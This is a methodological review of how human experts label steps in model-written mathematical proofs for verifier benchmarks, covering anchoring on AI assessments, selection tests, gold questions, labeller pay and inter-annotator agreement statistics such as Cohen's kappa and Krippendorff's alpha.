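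Labellers flagged a proof for discussion and adjudication when they were unsure whether a problem was fatal, recoverable or not an error. This helps when labellers recognise their doubts, but only an independent second reading would reveal the mistakes they make with confidence.

The earlier project, by Wu and colleagues, had a stricter procedure in which three experts reviewed each solution. A solution was accepted as correct only if all three agreed, and as faulty only if at least two found an error within a two-step window. All three experts agreed on 77% of the faulty school-level solutions in the test set and 85% of the faulty competition-level ones. Kong and colleagues may have done something similar, but their paper doesn't mention it.

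### Model assessments in view

Labellers saw the proof, an official solution where available, and several model-written assessments with analyses of errors and predictions of the first wrong step. They were instructed not to trust these assessments by default and to rely on their own mathematical judgement.

Checking a suspected gap usually takes less time than finding one in a long proof, though Kong and colleagues give no timings. A model may also flag a gap that a tired reader misses. The risk is anchoring, which *The LLM Effect* (2024) describes as the heavy influence of an initial piece of information on later decisions. For example, a labeller who has just read that step 4 is wrong may read step 9 less carefully.

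Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, looked for this effect in a similar setting. Their judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying, graded over 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. After several hundred proofs, the team began showing the judges notes from OpenAI's o4-mini, which listed up to four possible problems but gave no verdict. The judges reported working faster and detecting errors more accurately.

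The team then compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because the mix of problems also changed during the project and could have hidden a small shift. The team left the notes out when they tested how well o4-mini could select the best of several proofs.

Research on translation offers firmer numbers. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in short passages, either from scratch or by editing marks that an AI had already made:

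| | From scratch | Editing AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average quality score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |

Translators worked only about 10% faster per passage. The saving per error was much larger because they ended up with more than three times as many marks, close to the 1.51 per passage that the AI had supplied. The AI's marks clearly influenced the result, although some of the extra errors may be real ones that people working alone had missed.

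However, the translators kept checking the text themselves. When Zouhar and colleagues planted errors that the AI had left unmarked, translators who saw AI marks caught 71% of them, compared with 56% for those working from scratch. But a planted error could be obvious, such as a mention of squirrels in a sentence about a meeting, so this is weak evidence that a mathematician would spot a subtle gap that the models had missed.

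Stable behaviour doesn't rule out anchoring either. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted about 70% of a model's suggestions throughout, so they hadn't become more trusting over time, but the suggestions could have influenced them from the start. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether experts are less prone to it.

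The selection of proofs for VerifierBench may have made labellers less likely to follow the assessments blindly. If the assessments came from the verifier that had given inconsistent verdicts, labellers often saw conflicting opinions rather than a unanimous verdict. Errors that every assessment missed remain the greater danger, because labellers may miss them too.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple safeguard of showing people the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. Doing this for every proof would lose much of the time saved, but Kong and colleagues could do it for a sample and count how many labels change.

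### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues score verifiers in two ways. One counts only the verdict on the whole proof. For the other, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acts as a "meta-verifier" and compares the verifier's reasons with the expert's record. It then assigns one of four levels, which would work out like this for the proof about primes:

| The verifier's response | Level |
|---|---|
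| Identifies the errors in steps 2 and 6 | exact match |
| Identifies only the error in step 6 | basic match |
| Identifies only the error in step 2 | poor match |
| Accepts the proof | wrong verdict |

The first three responses are equally good if only the verdict counts. In training, the team used the four levels as rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

Requiring matching reasons lowered the verifiers' average Balanced F1 by 9.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on this measure, at 65.1, and no model scored above 55.8% on the faulty proofs. In a separate test on 94 proofs that counted only verdicts, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 70.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.9, and the team's verifier, trained on the expert labels, scored 82.1. The team's verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

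The results on the 91 doctoral-level proofs, with matching reasons required, show how differently the models behave:

| Verifier | Score on correct proofs | Score on faulty proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0 |

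Gemini accepted nearly every correct proof but did badly on the faulty ones. GPT-5.5 did best on the faulty proofs but rejected almost half of the correct ones. Across all of VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 proofs that the experts had passed. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 faulty proofs, 51 of which contained an unjustified leap in reasoning.

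The distinction between fatal and recoverable errors has no effect on the verdict, because a proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. If the model had proved the theorem about primes flawlessly except for the wrong index in step 2, VerifierBench would class the proof as incorrect, and a verifier that accepted it would get no credit. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the appendix that recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof. It also means the verdict can depend on whether an expert regards an omission as a small error or as normal mathematical style, and GPT-5.5 and the experts often disagreed about that.

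### Drawing the line consistently

The two definitions also overlap, because "fatal" describes what an error does to the proof as written and "recoverable" describes how easily someone could repair it. The missing step in the proof about circles is fatal because the conclusion depends on it. But the existence of a shortest curve is a known result, so another expert might mark the error as recoverable, arguing that one added sentence citing the result would repair the proof. The choice affects verifiers' scores. A verifier that noticed only the sign problem in step 6 would get a poor match under the published label, but could get a basic match if both errors were marked recoverable.

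In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four professors to score seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by at least three points on five of the proofs. Moore attributes the spread partly to different judgements of how serious an error was, so labellers may also disagree about which errors are fatal. But the study is tiny, and the professors were also judging how well the students understood the material, which labellers of model-written proofs don't need to do.

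Mathematicians can even disagree on whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement, with applied mathematicians more inclined to accept it than pure ones. But Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus among 94 mathematicians that typical proofs by standard methods were valid. That consensus about sound proofs doesn't show that mathematicians would agree about flawed ones, as AdvancedMathBench requires.

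The most encouraging evidence comes from the Open Proof Corpus, whose judges also had to separate small faults from serious ones. Dekoninck and colleagues told the judges to accept any proof that would earn at least five of seven points in a competition. Judges could accept a proof with a calculation error or missing case that was easy to fix, but not one that generalised from a pattern without proof. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error.

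Specific examples like these probably help, and the earlier project's limit of two or three sentences for a repair might too. VerifierBench is harder to label because many of its problems are more advanced and the team chose proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. These proofs are likely to include many borderline gaps, so the 90% from the Open Proof Corpus is probably too high an estimate for VerifierBench's labels.

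## How labellers are selected and what selection tests show

Most projects describe their labellers by level of education, and several also tested candidates before letting them label. Researchers need to know how often a person labels a step correctly, and a degree or test score is indirect evidence of that. The strength of this evidence depends on who applies, what the test contains and how long the test is.

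### Recruits, contractors, authors and volunteers

Students and graduates do much of this work. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ProJudgeBench, a benchmark of scientific problems labelled by six people with expertise at undergraduate level or above. Like the ProcessBench labellers, they had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They read a reference solution to each problem before judging a model's attempt. They then marked every step as correct or incorrect, chose one of seven error types for each incorrect step and explained what had caused the error. Only a quarter of the cases are mathematics, and the rest are physics, chemistry and biology.

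Labellers labelled a random sample of the solutions twice so that the team could measure agreement. The team sent a solution back if the two sets of labels differed a lot, or if labels were missing or contradictory, such as an error type on a step marked correct. Labellers met regularly to discuss hard cases, and the team updated the written guidelines as new cases came up.

For *LSR-Ben*, the researchers matched labellers to subjects, so someone with a bachelor's degree in physics judged the physics solutions. For the logic problems, they hired a labelling company, which found people with bachelor's degrees. Everyone had to pass a test and complete training, and could skip any item they felt they didn't know enough to judge. The labellers marked the first error in each solution, as in ProcessBench, but none of the problems come from mathematics.

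LSR-Ben used two routes, which allows a rough comparison between them. After up to two rounds of discussion, all three labellers agreed on an average of 82% of the science items and 80% of the logic items. These figures don't favour either route, but the tasks are so different that there could easily be a real difference between the groups that the figures don't show.

Companies can supply more labellers, but researchers see less of how these labellers are chosen. Turing provided Hard2Verify's 52 labellers, and OpenAI credits another company, Scale, alongside the people who labelled PRM800K. With so many people, each may label only a few solutions. Hard2Verify had 200, so each labeller averaged about four in the first round. ProJudgeBench's six labellers had 2,000 model-written solutions, or more than 330 each. A group of six can learn to apply a rubric the same way, but one person's bad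 habit affects a sixth of the benchmark.

A paper's authors know its rubric best, but they are few and have a stake in the results, so they are better suited to preparing a test than to labelling in bulk. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) concerns whether two correct solutions to a mathematical problem take the same approach. The authors labelled the approaches themselves to assemble a balanced set of pairs, then hid those labels from the graduate students who judged the pairs.

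Those students were unpaid volunteers. In *PRMBench* (2025), five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked a mathematical benchmark in which a language model had inserted errors into correct solutions. Volunteers suit small checking jobs like these, but it would be much harder to find people willing to spend 90 minutes on each of many Olympiad proofs without pay.

### Work that resembles step labelling

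Some of the most detailed accounts of recruitment come from projects whose task differed slightly from step labelling. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of Olympiad problems in mathematics and three sciences, each with several images. A language model wrote solutions, and graduate students or other experts checked them for invalid inferences, calculation errors and missing steps. They read the solutions much as step labellers would, but produced corrected solutions instead of labels. They could make minor edits, revise a solution or write a new one. In a separate analysis of 100 model outputs, experts looked for the first fatal error, which is much closer to step labelling.

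*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 science and engineering graduates and 10 reviewers to label mathematical questions and whole answers by type of error. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 17 people with at least a master's degree to check university exam problems and the reasoning in course instructors' reference solutions.

In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which comes closest to the mathematical efforts, trained people with bachelor's or graduate degrees checked step labels that language models had given. They counted a label as right only if the model's reason for it was also acceptable. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 67% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 73%. The checkers read each model's reasons before deciding, so anchoring could have affected these figures.

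### What a test of 30 questions can tell

OMIBench's candidates took a 30-item test and had to agree with an expert answer key at least 80% of the time, which means 24 right answers. OpenAI's entrance test for PRM800K also had 30 questions, but its 75% pass mark required 23. If a candidate has probability p of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting exactly k right is

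C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 30. Adding up the chances for every passing score gives the chance of passing. The table compares the two tests with DeepMind's, which required three right out of four:

| True accuracy | 3 of 4 (DeepMind) | 23 of 30 (OpenAI) | 24 of 30 (OMIBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| 80% | 82% | 76% | 61% |
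| 90% | 95% | 99% | 97% |

A 30-question test almost never rejects a very good labeller, but it lets in a fair number of mediocre ones. Raising the pass mark by one question keeps out many of them, but also rejects more people who are right 80% of the time. DeepMind's test could do little more than screen out people who clearly couldn't do the task. However, finding the first mistake in a whole solution is harder than judging a single step, so the same percentage score indicates more skill on DeepMind's test.

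The score is also an imprecise measure of an individual's accuracy. Someone who gets 24 out of 30 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between about 63% and 90%. With a 75% pass mark, a test would need roughly 230 questions to give a labeller whose true accuracy is 70% only a one-in-twenty chance of passing, and few candidates would complete a test that long for a job they might not get.

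How accurate the admitted labellers are also depends on who applied. Suppose 100 people take OpenAI's test, of whom 60 have a true accuracy of 70%, 30 have 80% and 10 have 90%. About 50 would pass, with 17 from the first group, 23 from the second and 10 from the third. A third of those admitted would still mislabel 30% of steps, and average accuracy would rise only from 75% to 79%. If most applicants had an accuracy of 90%, nearly everyone who passed would be good, but mainly because most applicants already were.

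### Why gold questions must include correct steps

If a test contained only wrong steps, someone who rejected everything would get full marks. Someone who approved everything could also do well if most of the steps were correct. Ai and colleagues report that 21.6% of the steps in ProJudgeBench are wrong, so a person who approved every step without reading it would be right 78.4% of the time. On a test of 30 steps drawn at random from that benchmark, with a pass mark of 23, this person would pass about 69% of the time.

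An even split stops both shortcuts, but a single total can still hide a weakness. On a test with 15 correct and 15 wrong steps, a labeller who accepts 95% of the correct steps but catches only 60% of the wrong ones would average just over 23 right, which is enough for OpenAI's pass mark. That catch rate is a serious fault in someone whose job is to find errors. Setting a separate pass mark for each kind of step makes more sense, for the same reason that researchers report verifiers' accuracy on correct and incorrect steps separately.

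Tests that ask labellers to find the first error already check, to some extent, whether they accept correct steps, because a labeller who objects too early gets the position wrong. These tests also need solutions with no errors. Otherwise, a labeller can learn that every solution contains an error and keep looking until a harmless shortcut seems suspicious.

### Hidden tests and tired labellers

An entrance test can't detect a labeller who later becomes tired or careless, so OpenAI kept hiding gold questions in the ordinary work. The more of these questions there are, the sooner they reveal a decline.

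Suppose a labeller starts at 90% accuracy and slips to 70% after a few weeks. The researchers plant 15 gold questions in each round, about as many as OpenAI did, and investigate anyone who gets fewer than 11 right. This check would flag the labeller who has slipped in about 48% of rounds, and would wrongly flag someone still at 90% in about 1%. Over three rounds, the chance of catching the decline rises to about 86%. Pooling ten rounds gives 150 answers, a much better basis for judging a labeller than the 30 they gave on entry.

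Chen and colleagues checked finished work instead. Each week, senior reviewers re-examined a random 5% of OMIBench's new or revised items without knowing who had done them. This method needs no answer key in advance, and labellers can't recognise the test items because the reviewers choose them afterwards. However, it takes senior reviewers' time every week, while researchers can reuse a gold question with every labeller.

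### Degrees, medals and demonstrated skill

OMIBench also required its experts to have taken part in at least one competition and to be "trained to at least a bronze medal level". It is unclear from this wording whether they had to have won a medal. A labeller has to follow someone else's solution and notice what is wrong with it, which is a different task from solving competition problems.

Expertise helps with solving. On 52 of OMIBench's problems, human experts got more than 80% right, while trained non-experts got a little over 57%. But being better at solving doesn't always mean being better at checking, at least for language models. Kong and colleagues report that on AdvancedMathBench's undergraduate problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 for writing proofs and GLM-5.2 scored 44.5. GLM did better at checking proofs when the models had to give the right reasons, scoring 63.3 to Opus's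 51.0. People may well be different, but the result is a reason not to treat a medal as proof of skill at labelling.

Teaching experience may be a more relevant qualification, since teachers regularly work out where a student went wrong. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, required the doctoral students who judged risks to have at least two years of teaching experience.

There is little direct evidence that degrees or entrance tests predict accurate labels. ProcessBench's doctoral-level labellers still disagreed often, and DeepMind had to discard the work of four people who had passed its test. A convincing study would have labellers with different qualifications judge the same steps, then compare their accuracy with their degrees and test scores. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* leaves the related question of how agreement varies with labellers' mathematical background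 to future work.

Liang and colleagues relied more on the work itself, excluding everything a labeller had done if their accuracy, measured against the labels settled after review, fell below 90%. Accuracy on the job is better evidence of skill than any entrance test because it covers the actual task and many more items. However, this measure penalises a labeller for noticing an error that everyone else has missed.

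### Pay and hours

Published pay rates are low for work that needs a degree. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) report one of the higher rates in *Knowing Before Saying*, paid to master's students who compared whole mathematical answers with reference answers.

| Project | Who did the work | Task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | master's students | judging whole answers | €16 an hour |
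| *SafeTutors* | doctoral students | judging risks in tutoring | $15 an hour |
| *LSR-Ben* | people with bachelor's degrees | finding the first error | $2 per item, about $12 an hour |
| *SafeTutors* | online crowd workers with degrees | rating tutoring | $10 an hour |
| *SafeTutors* | undergraduates | checking subject content | $5 an hour |
| Chen and colleagues | graduate students and experts | reviewing solutions | $5 per sample |
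| *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* | graduate students | comparing approaches | none |

None of these rates is for step labels in mathematics, though LSR-Ben's is the closest. LSR-Ben based its payment on a pilot in which an item took about ten minutes. When payment is per item, a labeller who finishes in five minutes earns twice as much an hour, and the quickest answer is usually that there is no error, so hidden gold questions matter more.

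LSR-Ben's solutions average 13.7 steps, so a labeller who reads to the end in ten minutes has about 44 seconds per step. Hard2Verify's first labellers took almost ten minutes per step because the material was much harder and the steps were longer. With labelling times this different, price per label is almost useless for comparing projects.

Counting the items it later discarded, LSR-Ben must have paid for about 12,700 labels, at a total cost of roughly $25,000. Liang and colleagues put the cost of their two-month effort at about $50,000. That is about $13 per item if it covers only the 4,000 questions, or about $8 if it also covers the 2,000 answers. Gao and colleagues report 945 hours of expert work, an average of 56 hours per person. Hard2Verify took just over 500 hours, or fewer than ten per person.

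### What papers commonly leave out

A reader who wants to judge a selection process needs several figures that are often missing:

- **The number of applicants and the failure rate.** DeepMind reported both, but the descriptions of the tests for OMIBench, LSR-Ben and ProJudgeBench give neither, so a reader can't tell whether the test excluded most people or nobody.
- **The test itself.** OMIBench's length and pass mark are public. "Mandatory competency assessment", LSR-Ben's phrase, could mean four questions or 400. The mix of correct and wrong items matters just as much.
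- **Labels per person.** Averages can mislead, because a few people often do most of the work. If one of Hard2Verify's 52 labellers had handled 40 solutions, that person's judgement would have shaped a fifth of the benchmark.
- **Removals.** Liang and colleagues state their 90% rule in the main text, but not how many people fell below it. That number would show how well their initial screening had worked.
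- **Pay.** Pandit and colleagues report how long the labelling took, but not what the labellers earned or whether they were paid by the hour or by the solution.

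## How agreement between labellers is measured

A selection test compares a labeller's labels with an answer key. The real labelling usually has no key, so researchers have two or more people label the same items and compare their labels. The measured agreement depends heavily on the formula and on what counts as one item.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of steps that two labellers label the same way. If they match on 90 of 100 steps, percentage agreement is 90%. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since two people who labelled steps "correct" or "incorrect" by tossing coins would agree on about half of them.

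Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It suits two labellers who have both labelled every item:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, meaning what the two would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but handed the labels out at random. If one labeller calls a share a of the steps correct and the other a share b, then

pₑ = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

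A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two labellers agree on 90 of the 100 steps, and each calls 50 steps correct and 50 incorrect. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

### When almost every step is correct

Now suppose the labellers still agree on 90 steps, but most steps are correct. Both call 86 steps correct and 4 incorrect. They disagree on the other 10, with each labeller calling 5 of them correct.

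| | Labels evenly split | Mostly "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 86 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 45 | 4 |
| Only the first says "incorrect" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says "incorrect" | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 83.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Each labeller now calls 91 steps correct, so chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836. Perfect agreement would be only 0.164 above chance, and the same ten disagreements reduce that margin by 0.10.

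The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the labelling, though statisticians sometimes call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa a paradox. Of the 14 steps that at least one labeller objected to, the labellers agreed on only 4. If the labels are meant to find errors, the 90% raw agreement is more misleading than the kappa.

Labellers agreed on 87% of DeepMind's solutions that reached the right answer, but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 80%. If both labellers approved the same share of solutions, each approved about 89%, and when one called a solution flawed, the other agreed only about 40% of the time.

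One of several remedies, prevalence-adjusted kappa, sets the chance term to 0.5 regardless of the labels. For two labels it equals 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.80 in both columns of the table. This is only percentage agreement on a different scale, so it hides the weakness again. Another remedy, Gwet's AC1, uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become less balanced. It gives 0.80 for the even split and 0.88 for the uneven one, even though the two labellers in the uneven case mostly disagree about which steps are wrong.

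A better remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. For "incorrect", this is twice the number of steps that both labellers called incorrect, divided by the total number of times the two of them used that label. In the uneven case, agreement is 2 × 4 / (9 + 9) = 44% for "incorrect" and 95% for "correct". Publishing the four counts is best, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

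### More labellers, missing labels and distances

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labels per item. Every item needs the same number of labels, but they may come from different people. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of labellers who agree:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of labels per item and nᵢⱼ is how many of them are label j. If two of three labellers call a step correct, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. Averaging Pᵢ over all items gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement is Σⱼ qⱼ², where qⱼ is the share of all labels that are label j, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

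*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to follow the calculation of Fleiss' kappa. Its benchmark, CodeRQ-Bench, tests whether evaluation methods can judge a model's reasoning about computer code. For two new parts of the benchmark, three experts independently judged whole chains of reasoning as correct or incorrect. In the part on summarising code, 6 of the 139 cases (4.32%) needed adjudication. When three people split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so observed agreement is 1 − (2/3) × 0.0432 = 0.971. The final labels were 112 correct and 27 incorrect, so chance agreement is about 0.687. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.971 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) = 0.91, as reported. The same calculation for the 252 bug-detection cases gives the reported 0.95.

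The gap between the two measures is more typical in *MARS* (2024), for which workers judged whether statements were plausible. Pairs of workers agreed 81% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.56.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It allows a different number of labels for each item and lets some disagreements count more than others:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Let d(a, b) be the distance between two labels, n the total number of labels and mᵢ the number on item i, leaving out items with only one label. Then

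Dₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ [1/(mᵢ − 1)] Σ d(a, b), with the inner sum over all ordered pairs of labels on item i;

Dₑ = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ d(a, b), with the sum over all ordered pairs of labels in the dataset.

For "correct" or "incorrect" labels, d is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they don't. With complete data and many items, alpha is then almost equal to Fleiss' kappa. For first-error labels, d could be the squared difference between step numbers, so that steps 3 and 4 are 1 apart and steps 3 and 9 are 36 apart. Alpha would suit ProcessBench, where some solutions had three labellers and others had five. However, researchers would have to decide how far "no error" is from step 9, which has no natural answer.

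### What counts as one item

One labeller might put the first error in a ten-step solution at step 3, while another puts it at step 5. If every step after the first error also counts as incorrect, steps 3 to 10 are incorrect according to the first labeller and steps 5 to 10 according to the second. They disagree only on steps 3 and 4.

| What counts as an item | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution, faulty or not | 1 | 100% |
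| Each step, with all later steps incorrect | 10 | 80% |
| Each step that both read before stopping | 3 | 67% |
| The position of the first error | 1 | 0% |

All four figures describe the same two judgements. The 80% mostly reflects the conversion rule, because neither labeller needs to have read steps 6 to 10. If the solution had twenty steps, the figure would rise to 90%, even though the labellers would disagree just as much about where the reasoning went wrong. Hard2Verify's rule against error carried forward can have a similar effect, since labellers who agree about an early mistake will also tend to agree about every step that depends on it.

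Researchers who care about where a solution goes wrong should therefore report how often labellers pick the same first error. This test is stricter, but labellers are unlikely to agree by chance because there are so many possible answers. DeepMind's labellers agreed on 92% of the doubly labelled training problems, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same, at 0.915.

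Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. In *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students in computer science labelled 775 steps from answers to factual questions. They gave each step one or two of 15 labels for its role in the reasoning. When only identical sets of labels counted as a match, they agreed on 51% of steps and kappa was 0.51. When a match only required one student's set to contain the other's, agreement rose to 83% and kappa to 0.83.

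Errors that spread over several steps allow a similar choice. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares two models that marked the ranges of steps where an agent had failed. Two ranges match if they share at least half of the steps they cover together. For example, "steps 3 to 10" and "steps 5 to 10" match because they share six of eight steps. Even so, the models' agreement on location, measured as an F1 score, was only between 0.51 and 0.73 across six tasks. Kappa for the type of failure was between 0.23 and 0.64, which makes the paper's description of agreement as "generally high" hard to accept.

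### Why a thousand steps are not a thousand pieces of evidence

Any agreement figure comes from a sample, so it needs an error range. The usual formula for a percentage's error range assumes the items are independent, which steps from the same solution are not. A labeller who misreads the problem will probably misjudge several steps in a row. Some solutions are also much harder than others, and if a rule automatically labels every step after the first error, one decision can determine most of the labels.

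If two labellers check 100 ten-step solutions and agree on every step in 80 of them and on half the steps in each of the other 20, they agree on 900 of the 1,000 steps, or 90%. The disagreements all come from 20 solutions, and another sample might easily have contained 14 or 26 like them, so the 95% range is about 86% to 94%. Treating the steps as independent would give too narrow a range, about 88% to 92%. The 1,000 steps give an estimate only about as precise as 225 independent steps would.

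Resampling by solution, a form of the bootstrap, gives such a range for any agreement measure:

1. Keep all the steps of each solution together, with both labellers' labels.
2. Draw 100 solutions at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate agreement or kappa from all the steps in the solutions drawn, including a new value for chance agreement.
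4. Repeat this a few thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest give the 95% range.

When a benchmark has several solutions to each problem, as Hard2Verify does, it is safer to draw whole problems than individual solutions, because a confusing problem can cause disagreement about all its solutions. The resulting range describes only the people who did the labelling, even if there were just two, and does not show how much other labellers would agree.

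### Comparing the reported figures

Two mathematical benchmarks with first-error labels may be less useful for comparison than they first appear. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people label 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, some of which had been rewritten to ask for computer code or to work backwards from the answer. Two people labelled each solution, and a supervisor settled any disagreement about the verdict or the first error. The team then rechecked half the labelled questions, and the authors inspected about 10%.

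Their account of this procedure omits how often the two labellers differed. This is frustrating, because somebody had to flag every difference for the supervisor, so the number must have been easy to obtain.

The paper does compare experts with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a different task. Both judged whether 1,668 explanations were right, all from models that had already found the right step. They agreed on 82%, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.60. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 218 of the 626 explanations that the experts rejected.

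*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 5,975 solutions in seven subjects, including 918 in mathematics. Two labellers again worked on each solution, a quality controller ruled on their differences, and other labellers reviewed the result. The paper reports a 92% agreement rate, but this is how often one author agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's scoring of 100 explanations, not how often labellers agreed with each other. In mathematics, the author and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 10 of 13 explanations, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 92%.

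Papers in other fields give more complete figures. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tested whether each step of a model's reasoning was faithful to the documents the model had been given. Two pairs of people labelled separate parts of the 2,044-step test set, and a fifth person ruled on disagreements after discussing them with the pair. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error. The paper doesn't say outright that these figures were calculated before the discussions, but they almost certainly were, because afterwards each step would have had only one label.

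The team had chosen solutions on which three model judges disagreed, which makes the kappa of 0.82 more impressive. But labellers could first reject solutions as unsuitable, which may have removed some unclear ones. The labels were fairly balanced, with between 29% and 49% of steps unfaithful in each of the four source datasets. With that mix, 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91 or 92%.

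Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, report a kappa of only 0.12 on reasoning steps, but no people took part in that comparison. The work concerns models that search for documents to answer questions, and the model QwQ-32B supplied the step labels. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label a sample of 500 steps by the same rules:

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
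| Giving an answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| All valid labels | 499 | 80.6% | 0.61 |

An agreement of 56% and a kappa of 0.12 imply chance agreement of 50%, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement between the models rather than uneven label frequencies. With only 50 steps, the result is also compatible with no agreement beyond chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds useful information. OpenAI's labellers probably had a similar difficulty choosing between "great" and "okay". In a separate check, members of the research team labelled 50 complete solutions and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, but the paper gives no kappa.

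| Benchmark or project | Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement | Before or after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | two labellers | first error | not given | – |
| MR-GSM8K | experts and a model | explanations | 82%, κ about 0.60 | no discussion |
| MR-Ben | two labellers | first error | not given | – |
| MR-Ben | an author and a model | explanations | 92% | no discussion |
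| GRACE | pairs of labellers | steps | κ 0.82 | almost certainly before |
| CodeRQ-Bench | three labellers | whole chains of reasoning | κ 0.91 and 0.95 | before |
| PRO-Step | two models | steps | κ 0.61 | no discussion |
| PRO-Step | researchers and a model | steps | 84% | none reported |

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. PRO-Step's overall kappa of 0.6104 barely counts as substantial. CodeRQ-Bench's high figures come from three people who had written the labelling guidelines together, and new recruits could not match their agreement so easily.

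Agreement measured after labellers discuss their labels shows how often they could be brought to the same view. LSR-Ben's 82% on science problems was measured this way. Such a figure can show how many disagreements remain, but not whether another group would produce the same labels from the written rules.

### Settling the disagreements

A majority vote takes little effort and is easy to reproduce. If three labellers each label 80% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority label is correct for 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of steps. If labellers instead mark only the first wrong step, all three may choose different steps, leaving no majority.

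Voting also suits mathematics less well than matters of opinion. If one labeller finds a counterexample to a step and the other two have overlooked the problem, that labeller's judgement should stand. Adjudication allows this because labellers can explain their reasons, but the outcome then depends on who adjudicates and on how willing a junior labeller is to contradict a senior one.

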